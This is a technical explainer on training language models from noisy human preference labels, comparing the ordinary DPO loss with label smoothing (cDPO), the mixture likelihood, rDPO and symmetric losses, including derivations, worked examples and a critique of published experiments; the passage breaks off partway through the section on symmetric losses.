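# Noise-robust preference losses as a substitute for annotation filtering

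## Wrong preference labels and the two places to deal with them

Language models can learn from human comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better response. The prompt, responses and mark form a preference pair, and developers train on thousands of these pairs to make a model more helpful or less harmful. Some of the marks are wrong. Developers can filter the data before training, looking for wrong marks and deleting or correcting them. Or they can leave the wrong marks in and change the loss, the quantity that training minimises, to a noise-robust one, so that a wrong mark does less damage.

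### The ordinary loss

Most preference training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a numerical reward r(x, y). The chance that an annotator prefers response a to response b then depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

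Under this model, annotators are equally likely to choose either response when the rewards are equal. They choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 90% of the time when they differ by 2.2. They therefore sometimes choose the lower-reward response, and do so more often when the two rewards are close.

A reward model is a network that learns r from preference pairs. Let the margin z be its score for the response labelled better minus its score for the other. The model then gives the recorded label the probability σ(z), and maximum-likelihood training minimises the average over all pairs of

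ordinary loss = −log σ(z)

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older pipeline, has a further stage that trains the language model to produce responses the reward model scores highly and penalizes it for drifting from a reference model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does without the separate reward model. The penalised objective has a known solution: the best language model π gives response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of the other, so with a as the response labelled better the margin is

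z = β [log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − log(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x))]

and the DPO loss is again −log σ(z). What holds for the ordinary loss as a function of z therefore holds for reward models and for DPO alike.

The slope of the loss with respect to z is −σ(−z). Its size, σ(−z), is the gradient weight, which measures how strongly a pair pushes the model towards its recorded label. The weight is 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.95 at a margin of −3, so pairs that the model orders differently from the annotator affect training much more than pairs it orders the same way. Rafailov and colleagues describe the weight as higher "when reward estimate is wrong", and they found that a naive version of DPO without it could make the language model degenerate. But the weight is calculated from the recorded label, which may itself be wrong. When the model orders a pair correctly and the annotator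 marked the wrong response, z is negative and the mistaken label gets close to the maximum weight.

### Slips, chance variation and disagreement

Papers on preference data use "noise" to mean at least three different things. The simplest is a slip, where an annotator misreads a response, gets tired or clicks the wrong button, and would correct the label on a second look. The recorded label is then the reverse of the correct one, which is called a flip. The share of labels that are flipped is the flip rate η.

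The Bradley-Terry model already allows for chance variation in labels. Suppose annotators prefer the first of two close responses with probability 0.6. Out of 100 labels, about 40 will favour the second, and none of these needs correcting, because the ordinary loss reaches its minimum at σ(z) = 0.6, which is the right answer. A filter that deleted those 40 would leave data in which the first response always wins. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2026) model wrong labels and chance variation separately. One model flips labels at a fixed rate, and the other draws each label with a probability that depends on the reward difference.

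People also genuinely disagree about which response is better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. If 70% of annotators want the detailed answer and 30% the short one, each of them may be quite certain, and the 30% have made no mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on language research that traces disagreement to ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values. Experts disagree too, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety ratings in mental health, describes their disagreement as normative and based on their different frameworks.

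A dataset with one label per pair can't show whether a minority label is a slip, a draw from the less likely side of a 60–40 preference, or the settled view of someone with other tastes. The label may also reflect no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotation responses are "non-attitudes", which people produce on the spot without holding an opinion. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so it would not average out. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Deciding whose labels are noise can therefore change what the model learns, though the new verdicts were not necessarily more accurate.

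### How often labels are "wrong"

The most common estimate of the noise rate in preference labels in this literature is 20 to 40%. It comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which defines a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's view, and collects rates from earlier work. Human labellers had noise rates of 19 to 37% on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. An AI judge had rates of 22% on summaries of Reddit posts and about 41% on Meta's helpfulness and safety data. Reward models had rates of 21 to 37% on several datasets.

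In the human figure, by contrast, "wrong" means that two people disagreed, and neither was the reference. The figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which 58 people compared model answers. Two labellers disagreed 19% of the time when both named a winner, and 37% of the time when ties were included. Most of the labellers were graduate students, whom the study treats as experts, not crowd workers as Gao and colleagues describe them. If both labellers had erred independently and at the same rate against a single right answer, 19% disagreement would correspond to an error rate of about 11% each. The AI judge's range on the same benchmark, 15 to 34%, comes from GPT-4's agreement with these labellers, and any departure from a human label counts as noise, whichever side was right.

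When a labeller's choice in that study differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the labeller GPT-4's judgement. Labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. This suggests that perhaps a third of the disagreements were slips by the labellers, although some labellers may have deferred to a fluent argument.

Chance variation alone can also produce rates of this size. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used rewards from a 70-billion-parameter reward model to compute Bradley-Terry probabilities for 300,000 pairs, then drew labels from those probabilities. In 33.6% of the pairs, the label favoured the response with the lower reward, even though the simulation included no annotator mistakes or differences in values. The percentage depends on the scale of that model's rewards, but it shows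 that a disagreement rate of 30% need not mean a flip rate of 30%. A loss or filter that takes η = 0.3 from such a figure probably corrects too much.

### What random flips do to the ordinary loss

The simplest kind of error is the random flip, which strikes every pair with the same probability η whatever its content. (Systematic error, such as a habit of favouring longer answers, behaves differently, and a later section takes it up.) Let p be the true probability that annotators prefer the first response. A recorded label favours the first response either because the annotator preferred it and no flip occurred, or because the annotator preferred the second and a flip did occur:

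p' = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η

With p = 0.9 and η = 0.2, this gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Rearranging the formula gives p' − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½). As long as η is below one half, p' lies on the same side of one half as p, so the labels still favor the better response more often than not. Given enough labels for this pair, σ(z) settles at 0.74 under the ordinary loss instead of 0.9. The responses keep their order, but the margin z shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05.

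The shrinkage is uneven, as the values for η = 0.2 show:

| True probability p | True margin | Probability after flips p' | Margin after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 |
| 1.00 | unbounded | 0.80 | 1.39 |

Margins shrink the most for strong preferences, and none can exceed log((1 − η)/η), which is 1.39 here. As a result, clear and overwhelming preferences end up with similar margins.

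Flipped labels also no longer fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9 and B beats C with probability 0.9. The true margins are about 2.20 each and add up to 4.39, so A should beat C almost 99% of the time. After 20% of the labels are flipped, the margins between A and B and between B and C are 1.05 each. The model requires the margin between A and C to be their sum, 2.09, but it is 1.34. No set of three rewards reproduces all three margins, so the ordinary loss can only fit them approximately.

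### Why the surviving order is not enough

All this assumes many labels for every comparison, but real datasets are finite, and flips weaken the signal in them. The gap between p' and one half is 1 − 2η times the original gap, and the number of labels needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. Detecting the preference therefore takes roughly 2.8 times as many labels at η = 0.2 and 25 times as many at η = 0.4.

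Im and Li prove a result of this form for DPO and related losses. They assume that each response is a single token and that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere, one for each correct answer. A parameter γ measures how tight the clusters are. If they are tight and far enough apart, the error rate on new pairs stays close to zero for flip rates η up to ½ minus a term that shrinks as the number of training pairs grows. For looser clusters, the number of training pairs needed to withstand a flip rate η grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2η)²), up to logarithmic factors. Near η = ½, the error rate rises roughly linearly towards ½, the error rate of random guessing.

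Im and Li then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on two sets of questions about model behaviour and flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for the behaviour whose two answer classes were further apart in the model's representations. Among the models tested, an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separated the classes best and was the most robust to flipped labels, while a smaller 3-billion-parameter model did worst on both. Im and Li therefore recommend checking the separation before training and using a noise-aware loss where it is poor. This is plausible, but their experiments compared only standard losses, so they did not test the advice about noise-aware losses.

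Their guarantee covers only the stretch of training in which the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. It does not cover a model that has memorised its labels, which is where the ordinary loss is weakest. If a model has learned to put the better response ahead by a margin of 3 on every pair, and 20% of the labels are flipped, each flipped pair has a gradient weight of 0.95 and each correct pair 0.05. The flipped pairs then supply about 83% of the total gradient weight. If the model cannot tell flipped pairs from correct ones, their opposing gradients balance at a margin of 1.39, the ceiling in the table above. But a large network can often tell them apart by learning from a prompt's particular wording that the pair's label is flipped, which lets it lower the loss on flipped and correct pairs alike.

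The ordinary loss does not stop this process. Once every recorded label has a positive margin, doubling all the margins lowers the loss further, and the loss approaches zero only as the margins grow without limit. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding theorem for a family of losses that use graded labels ("slightly better", "significantly better"), and adds a penalty to keep the solution finite. With one label per pair, a flexible model can therefore end near certainty on each label, including the wrong ones, rather than at 0.74. It can then carry what it learned from the wrong labels over to similar prompts. Gao and colleagues found in their own experiments that performance fell as the noise rate rose, and they cite earlier findings that deep networks are prone to overfit in this way.

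How much wrong labels harm a reward model depends on the training run. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a share of the labels in HelpSteer2, which have seven levels from −3 to +3, with random ones, then trained reward models for five epochs (passes through the data). The average score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, fell from 0.843 with clean labels to 0.804, 0.757, 0.722 and 0.532 with 25, 50, 75 and 100% random labels. Training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, so the models had not fully memorised the random labels.

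These percentages overstate how many preferences were reversed. A uniform draw over seven levels reverses a preference only three times in seven, so 25% corruption flips about 11% of labels and 50% flips about 21%. The paper describes performance at 25% as matching the clean baseline, which is true on a second benchmark, RM-Bench (0.655 against 0.654), but not on RewardBench. However, moving labels up or down by one level did almost no harm, and those runs scored between 0.808 and 0.846, so a drop to 0.804 is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs, while the drop to 0.757 is clearly larger. The small effect of one-level shifts is not very surprising, since they can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it.

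Aouad and colleagues tested the milder case of chance variation in labels, using a single pass through the data, which leaves little room for memorising. They had previously found that the best achievable reward grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The same curve fitted the results with sampled labels somewhat less closely. For their smallest reward model, the share of variance it explained fell from 0.992 to 0.951. They suggest that noisy labels need more comparisons before the noise averages out. The fit tests only the shape of the curve, so it doesn't show how much the noise lowered the reward at a given M.

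The damage therefore depends on the flip rate, the number of pairs, how well the model separates them and how long it trains. To limit it by filtering, a developer has to recognise wrong labels without also discarding close calls and minority views, and accept a smaller dataset. Changing the loss keeps every pair, but each robust loss relies on an assumption about how the errors arose, which may be false.

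## Losses that assume one known flip rate

The simplest robust losses assume that labels are flipped at random, with the same probability ε for every pair. The developer chooses ε. Label smoothing (cDPO), the mixture likelihood and rDPO all make this assumption, but they use it very differently. For example, at ε = 0.2, when a model gives a recorded label a probability of 0.1, rDPO pushes the model towards that label about six times as hard as the mixture likelihood does.

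The derivations below suppose that ε equals the actual flip rate η. (A later section takes up how to choose ε and what a wrong choice does.) Write ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) for the ordinary loss. Then ℓ(−z) is the loss the same pair would have if the annotator had marked the other response, and a line of algebra gives

ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z

With this identity, cDPO and rDPO both reduce to the ordinary loss plus a straight line.

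### Label smoothing

If a label is right with probability 1 − ε, an obvious step is to train towards 1 − ε instead of 1. This is label smoothing, which developers of image classifiers had long used against overfitting. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, applied it to preference pairs in a 2023 note and called the result conservative DPO:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + εz

The added term εz penalises large margins. The ordinary loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the cDPO loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 at ε = 0.1 and 1.39 at ε = 0.2. A model flexible enough to memorise its training labels therefore stops at 80% certainty on each label when ε = 0.2, and it still learns the reversed preference from labels that are wrong.

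Smoothing adds to the effect of the flips on the average label. In the running example, annotators prefer the first response with probability p = 0.9, and flips at η = 0.2 reduce its share of the recorded labels to 0.74. Smoothing at ε = 0.2 gives the recorded winner a weight of 0.8 and the loser 0.2, so the average target becomes 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. The flips and the smoothing each multiply the average's distance from one half by 0.6.

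Lukasik and colleagues described this puzzle for ordinary classification in 2020. Label smoothing is mathematically the same as adding more symmetric noise, yet they found it competitive with methods that correct for noise. It seems to help by keeping the model from fitting every label closely, but it also makes the margins too small. The two responses stay in the same order, since 0.644 is still above one half.

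### The mixture likelihood

One can instead leave the labels alone and put the flip into the model's prediction. If σ(z) is the model's probability for the true preference, random flips make its probability for the recorded label (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z), and maximum likelihood gives

mixture loss = −log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)] = −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)]

In the example, the best fit matches the predicted share of recorded labels to the observed share, so 0.2 + 0.6σ(z) = 0.74 and σ(z) = 0.9. The ε terms account for the flips, and the reward inside σ describes the annotators' actual preference.

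Christiano, Leike and colleagues' 2017 work on training agents from human comparisons is usually credited with bringing this idea into preference learning. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make occasional mistakes however large the difference in reward. A random answer is right half the time, so this corresponds to a flip rate of ε = 0.05 and keeps the predicted probability of a label between 0.05 and 0.95.

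Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) show in *Provably Robust DPO* that the cDPO loss is an upper bound on the mixture loss, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The two losses are equal at a margin of zero, but the bound is loose elsewhere. At ε = 0.2, the mixture loss stays between 0.22 and 1.61, while the cDPO loss grows without limit as the margin moves away from zero in either direction. Minimising the cDPO loss therefore does not minimise the mixture loss, which is why cDPO settles at 0.644 and the mixture at 0.9.

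### rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that anyone can compute from noisy labels but whose average over the flips equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. One way to find it is to look for weights a and b such that aℓ(z) + bℓ(−z) has this property. With z measured for the true label, the noisy label gives aℓ(z) + bℓ(−z) with probability 1 − ε and aℓ(−z) + bℓ(z) with probability ε. For the average to be ℓ(z), the weights must satisfy

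(1 − ε)a + εb = 1 and (1 − ε)b + εa = 0

The solution is a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), which gives

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε)

Averaging over flips shows that this loss is unbiased. The coefficient of ℓ(z) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1 because the numerator simplifies to 1 − 2ε. The coefficient of ℓ(−z) is [−ε(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)]/(1 − 2ε), which is zero.

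Suppose the model puts the truly better response ahead by 2.20 and ε = 0.2. The ordinary loss on a clean label is 0.105. The rDPO loss is −0.63 when the recorded label is right and 3.03 when it is wrong, so its expected value is 0.8 × (−0.63) + 0.2 × 3.03, which equals 0.105 apart from rounding. Neither individual value is close to the clean loss, so it takes many pairs for the average to approach it.

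The construction comes from classification, where Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues published it in 2013 for two-class problems with noisy labels. Natarajan is also a co-author of rDPO. In 2017, Patrini and colleagues extended the construction to many classes with a matrix of flip probabilities. Their backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of that matrix, which gives the rDPO formula when there are two classes and one flip rate. Their forward correction multiplies the model's predictions by the matrix, which gives the mixture likelihood.

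The averaging argument does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that one can replace ℓ with any other pairwise loss, or apply the correction to a reward model in RLHF. They also give a version for rankings of several responses.

### A biased loss can have an unbiased minimum

Chowdhury and colleagues call both cDPO and the mixture likelihood biased, because the average of either loss over the flips differs from the clean loss, and they present rDPO as the remedy. The criticism holds for cDPO, whose minimum is in the wrong place. It is much weaker for the mixture likelihood, whose minimum is in the right place, because training depends on where the minimum is and not on the value of the loss there.

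In the running example, the average clean loss and the average mixture loss both have their minimum at σ(z) = 0.9. The minimum value is 0.325 for the clean loss and 0.573 for the mixture loss. The mixture loss has a higher minimum because noisy labels are harder to predict than clean ones, no matter how good the model is.

Their second objection is that the log-odds of a preference differ with and without noise. They should differ in the mixture, which separates the log-odds of the recorded label (1.05) from those of the true preference (2.20) so that the policy can use the true preference's log-odds.

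| Loss | Learned probability | Margin z | Change in log-odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.74 | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| cDPO | 0.644 | 0.59 | 5.9 |
| Mixture likelihood | 0.90 | 2.20 | 22.0 |
| rDPO | 0.90 | 2.20 | 22.0 |

The last column shows the effect on DPO, where the margin is β times the change training makes in the log-odds of one response over the other, relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1, a common setting, cDPO moves the language model a little over a quarter as far as the true preference warrants. A smaller β would move it further, but no single β restores every margin because the shrinkage is uneven across pairs.

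The mixture and rDPO also remove the inconsistency that flips introduce between comparisons. When A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.9 each, both losses recover margins of 2.20 for A over B, 2.20 for B over C and 4.39 for A over C, which a single set of rewards can fit.

Because the rDPO loss is unbiased, a developer can compute it on noisy held-out pairs to estimate the clean loss. And if no parameter setting reproduces the true preferences, rDPO still tends toward the compromise that the ordinary loss would reach on clean labels, while the mixture may settle on a different one. If the model can represent the true preferences, though, standard maximum likelihood theory implies that, with enough data, no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller error than the mixture.

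### Gradient weights

Let q = σ(z) be the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The gradient weights, which are the downward slopes of the losses in z, are then

- ordinary: 1 − q
- cDPO: 1 − q − ε
- rDPO: 1 − q + ε/(1 − 2ε)
- mixture: (1 − 2ε)q(1 − q) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)q]

At ε = 0.2 they take these values:

| Probability q given to the label | Ordinary | cDPO | rDPO | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
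| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

cDPO subtracts the same 0.2 from the ordinary weight everywhere. A label that the model contradicts still gets more weight than any other, and a label that the model already gives more than 80% gets a negative weight, which pulls the margin back down.

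The mixture's weight, by contrast, peaks at one third, when q is also one third, and then falls towards zero as the model becomes surer that the label is wrong. The weight is the chance that the label is correct, given the model's prediction, minus q. At q = 0.1, that chance is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, so the label is more likely to have been flipped than to be correct.

rDPO raises the weight on a label that contradicts the model's preference from 0.90 to 1.23, and on any single flipped pair it does more harm than the ordinary loss. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that rDPO adds the same constant, ε/(1 − 2ε), to the weight of every pair, and correct pairs outnumber flipped ones. For example, if the model gives the truly better response a probability of 0.9 on a group of pairs and one-fifth of the labels are wrong, the correct labels push the margin up with weight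 0.433 and the wrong ones push it down with weight 1.233. The net push is 0.8 × 0.433 − 0.2 × 1.233 = 0.10, the same as the ordinary loss would give if every label were correct. With one-fifth of the labels wrong, the ordinary loss gives 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.10, which moves the margin back down towards 1.39.

The two corrected losses are more similar than they appear in the table. At any given margin size, the ratio between the weight of a flipped pair and the weight of a correct pair is the same for rDPO and the mixture. For example, the mixture's weights of 0.073 at q = 0.9 and 0.208 at q = 0.1 are both about 17% of rDPO's. The losses differ in how they weight pairs with large margins. Under the mixture, the weight of these pairs falls toward zero whether or not the model agrees with the label, while under rDPO it never does.

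The mixture loss can leave a model stuck if it starts out confidently wrong about some kind of prompt, because the loss treats the correct labels for those prompts as likely flips and they barely change the model. DPO training begins with every margin at zero, so the risk arises later, once the model has learned strong preferences. The ordinary DPO and rDPO losses are convex in z, so their gradients stay large in such a case.

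### Why rDPO needs a limit from outside

Label smoothing and rDPO can both be written as ℓ(z) + sz, with s = ε for label smoothing and s = −ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO. rDPO is therefore negative label smoothing. At ε = 0.2 its targets are 1.33 for the labelled winner and −0.33 for the loser, and at ε = 0.4 they are 3 and −2. Wei and colleagues studied this connection for classification in 2022. They found that ordinary smoothing stops helping at high noise rates, where noise has already blurred the signal, and that several established corrections for noisy labels resemble negative smoothing.

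No probability can reach a target of 1.33, so the rDPO loss on a single label has no minimum. As the margin grows, the loss falls almost linearly towards minus infinity. Its gradient weight stays above ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1, 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4. The ordinary loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, but its gradient weight soon becomes negligible.

Conflicting labels normally keep the margin finite. If the model can't tell a group of pairs apart and a share f of their labels favour the same side, rDPO settles at σ(z) = (f − ε)/(1 − 2ε). This gives a finite margin only when f lies between ε and 1 − ε. Suppose a dataset has ten labels for one comparison, with p = 0.9 and η = 0.2. On average 7.4 of them favour the first response, but the chance of eight or more is about one half, and then there is no finite best margin. The same limits on f apply to the mixture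 likelihood, but its weight approaches zero as the margin grows. Most preference datasets have a single label per pair, so f is 1 for any pair that the model can distinguish from all the others. A model that memorises its data can therefore lower the rDPO loss indefinitely, and it does so as readily on flipped labels as on correct ones.

Something other than the loss has to stop the margins from growing. In their theory, Chowdhury and colleagues assume a limit on the size of the parameters, which also limits the margins. In their film-review experiments, they trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each on a set of 10,000 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data, so the model had little time to memorise. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for the DPO part of the widely used training library TRL, lists default settings that shorten any gradient longer than 1.0 and reduce the learning rate steadily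 over training. These settings slow the growth of the margins but do not create a best margin, so the result can depend on when training stops.

The problem arises from combining the correction with a loss that flattens out at large margins. IPO, a 2023 alternative to DPO, uses a squared loss, (z − ½)², which rises again once the margin z passes ½. Applying the same correction to IPO gives z² − z/(1 − 2ε) + ¼, which has a finite minimum at z = 1/(2(1 − 2ε)), or 0.83 at ε = 0.2. Chowdhury and colleagues mention a robust IPO as a possible extension but did not test it.

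The correction also makes the loss more variable from pair to pair. Since ℓ(−z) − ℓ(z) = z, the variance of the rDPO loss over random flips is ε(1 − ε)z²/(1 − 2ε)². For a margin of 2.20 at ε = 0.2, the standard deviation is about 1.5, compared with a clean loss of 0.105. Chowdhury and colleagues give the variance without the (1 − 2ε)² divisor and note that it has an upper bound independent of ε. The bound is correct, and dividing the loss by 1 − 2ε does not move its minimum, but the useful signal in the undivided loss also shrinks as ε grows.

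### How much more data noise requires

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far the rDPO policy falls short of the best policy. With n preference pairs and d parameters, and other things equal, the shortfall in expected reward is at most proportional to

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

Holding the bound at a given level requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy pairs as clean ones, which is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of ε = 0.1 and 6.25 times as many at ε = 0.3.

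In the proof, the factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) comes from the curvature of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 1 − 2ε leaves its minimum in place. At the true parameters, each label's contribution to the gradient then averages zero and has a maximum size that does not depend on ε. But the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum, shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2ε. The estimation error is roughly the noise in the gradient divided by the curvature, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). Because the error falls as 1/√n, recovering the lost accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs.

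The theorem needs a good many assumptions:

- The Bradley-Terry model holds, flips are random, and the learner knows the flip rate.
- The best policy belongs to the class of policies under training, and its parameters are bounded.
- The policy is log-linear, meaning that the score of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features. In a language model this corresponds to training only the last layer.
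- The responses come from the starting model and vary in every direction of the feature space, so that the data contain information about every parameter.

For a policy that is a full neural network, the bound contains an additional term that does not shrink as n grows. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that rDPO approaches the best policy when fine-tuning a whole language model, which is how people generally use DPO. The constants are also too large for planning how many pairs to collect. One is the reciprocal of the sigmoid's lowest slope over the allowed margins. If margins can reach 4.6, that slope is about 0.01, and the required number of pairs contains the square of its reciprocal, a factor of about 10,000. This factor is the same for clean and noisy data, so only the ratio between their required numbers of pairs is informative.

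The theorem compares a bound for rDPO on noisy data with a bound for DPO on clean data, so it also doesn't show that rDPO beats the ordinary loss on the same noisy labels. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² is the same one that appeared earlier for counting labels, and Im and Li found the same dependence on the flip rate for standard losses. It reflects how little information a noisy label carries, and changing the loss can't recover the missing information. Given enough pairs, though, rDPO can restore the size of the margins.

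### The rDPO experiments

In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues took the first 20 tokens of film reviews from the IMDb dataset and generated four continuations of each with GPT-2 Large, a small, older language model that they had fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. They scored the continuations with a sentiment classifier and treated its score as the true reward. They formed all six pairs from each set of four and kept only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left 12,000 pairs, 10,000 of them for training. They then flipped each label with probability 0.4 and trained the model to write positive reviews. The comparison included IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss that is zero once the margin is large enough.

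| Mean reward | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, rDPO matched DPO on clean labels throughout. DPO's final score of 0.88 has a standard deviation of 0.32, about what would result if 88% of the reviews scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0. The scores are therefore roughly the share of positive reviews, and the deviations measure the spread between reviews, not between training runs. DPO moved from 0.93 to 0.72 and back up to 0.88 within one run, so its final difference from cDPO is not strong evidence that smoothing hurts. The gap between rDPO and the rest is larger and more consistent.

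However, the design favours rDPO in two ways. First, Chowdhury and colleagues used the true reward to discard close pairs before adding noise, which no developer with real data can do. The experiment therefore tests a robust loss on data already cleaned of ambiguous comparisons, so it can't show that the loss makes filtering unnecessary.

The filter also leaves labels without chance variation. Before the flips, the higher-scoring review always wins, so p = 1. After 40% flips, the ordinary loss has a target probability of 0.6 and a target margin of 0.41. For cDPO at ε = 0.4, the targets are 0.52 and 0.08. For rDPO, the target probability is (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2 = 1, so the target margin is unlimited on every pair. All the DPO variants used β = 0.1, so rDPO would tend to move the model much further from its starting point than the others. The score measures only positive sentiment and doesn't penalize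 drift from the starting model, so a loss that pushes harder has an advantage whether or not it handles noise better. Ordinary DPO with a smaller β might have closed part of the gap, and a comparison at equal distance from the starting model would have settled whether rDPO handles noise better.

The same correction helped in RLHF, where Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to the reward model and then trained the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Label smoothing beat the ordinary loss, the reverse of the DPO result. With unlimited data, all three reward models would rank the reviews in the same order, so the differences must come from finite data and the training process, which the derivations above mostly don't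 cover. In both families, the corrected version also scored highest across the sampling temperatures they tried, which control how varied the generated text is.

The second dataset, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, has an unknown amount of natural noise, and Chowdhury and colleagues added none. They tried rDPO with ε at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, found 0.1 best on held-out labels, and then trained DPO and cDPO for comparison. A judge model compared the new responses with the ones annotators had chosen, and they report how much each method improved the win rate over the starting model:

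| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The judge was Llama-2-13B-chat for the smaller model and GPT-4 for the larger one. The methods rank in the same order in both columns, which is mildly encouraging. But Chowdhury and colleagues give no margins of error, and they describe rDPO as significantly better without reporting a test. On GPT-2 Large, rDPO's lead over ordinary DPO is small enough to be due to chance. They also chose ε by rDPO's results and reused it for cDPO, which might have done better with less smoothing.

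### What training libraries offer

Hugging Face's TRL library offers rDPO as the loss type "robust", with ε set through "label_smoothing", which must be at least 0 and less than 0.5. The default is 0, which reduces rDPO to the ordinary DPO loss, so a user who selects "robust" but forgets to set ε gets plain DPO. The manual describes 0.1 as the typical value recommended in the rDPO paper, although Chowdhury and colleagues chose it as the best of four values on one dataset.

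The name "label_smoothing" is misleading for rDPO, which smooths in the opposite direction from cDPO. According to an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the setting gave cDPO with the default loss and rDPO with the robust loss. The same value of 0.1 would then shrink the margins under cDPO and enlarge them under rDPO. The current manual no longer mentions cDPO and documents the setting only for the robust loss and for EXO, an unrelated method. Anyone repeating an older experiment should therefore check which loss the installed version computes.

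Other libraries follow TRL. The DPO loss in torchtune, a fine-tuning library from PyTorch, is based on TRL's code and takes a smoothing parameter, and EasyDeL also has the "robust" option. TRL's current manual lists 15 loss types but not the mixture likelihood, even though it recovers the same margins as rDPO and gives far less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability. Developers have to implement it themselves, which takes about one line of code.

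## Losses that limit the influence of any single label

The mixture likelihood and rDPO both require the developer to supply a flip rate. Several newer losses don't need one because they change how much a label can influence training. Under the ordinary loss, a wrong label has more influence the better the model has learned the correct preference for that pair. The newer losses partly or completely reverse this pattern.

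### Symmetric losses

A loss φ is symmetric if, for every margin z,

φ(z) + φ(−z) = K

where K is a constant. The ordinary loss is not symmetric, since the two terms add up to 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 4.04 at a margin of 4.

Let L be a model's average loss on correct labels. A random flip replaces φ(z) with φ(−z), which equals K − φ(z), and does so with probability η. The average loss on noisy labels is then

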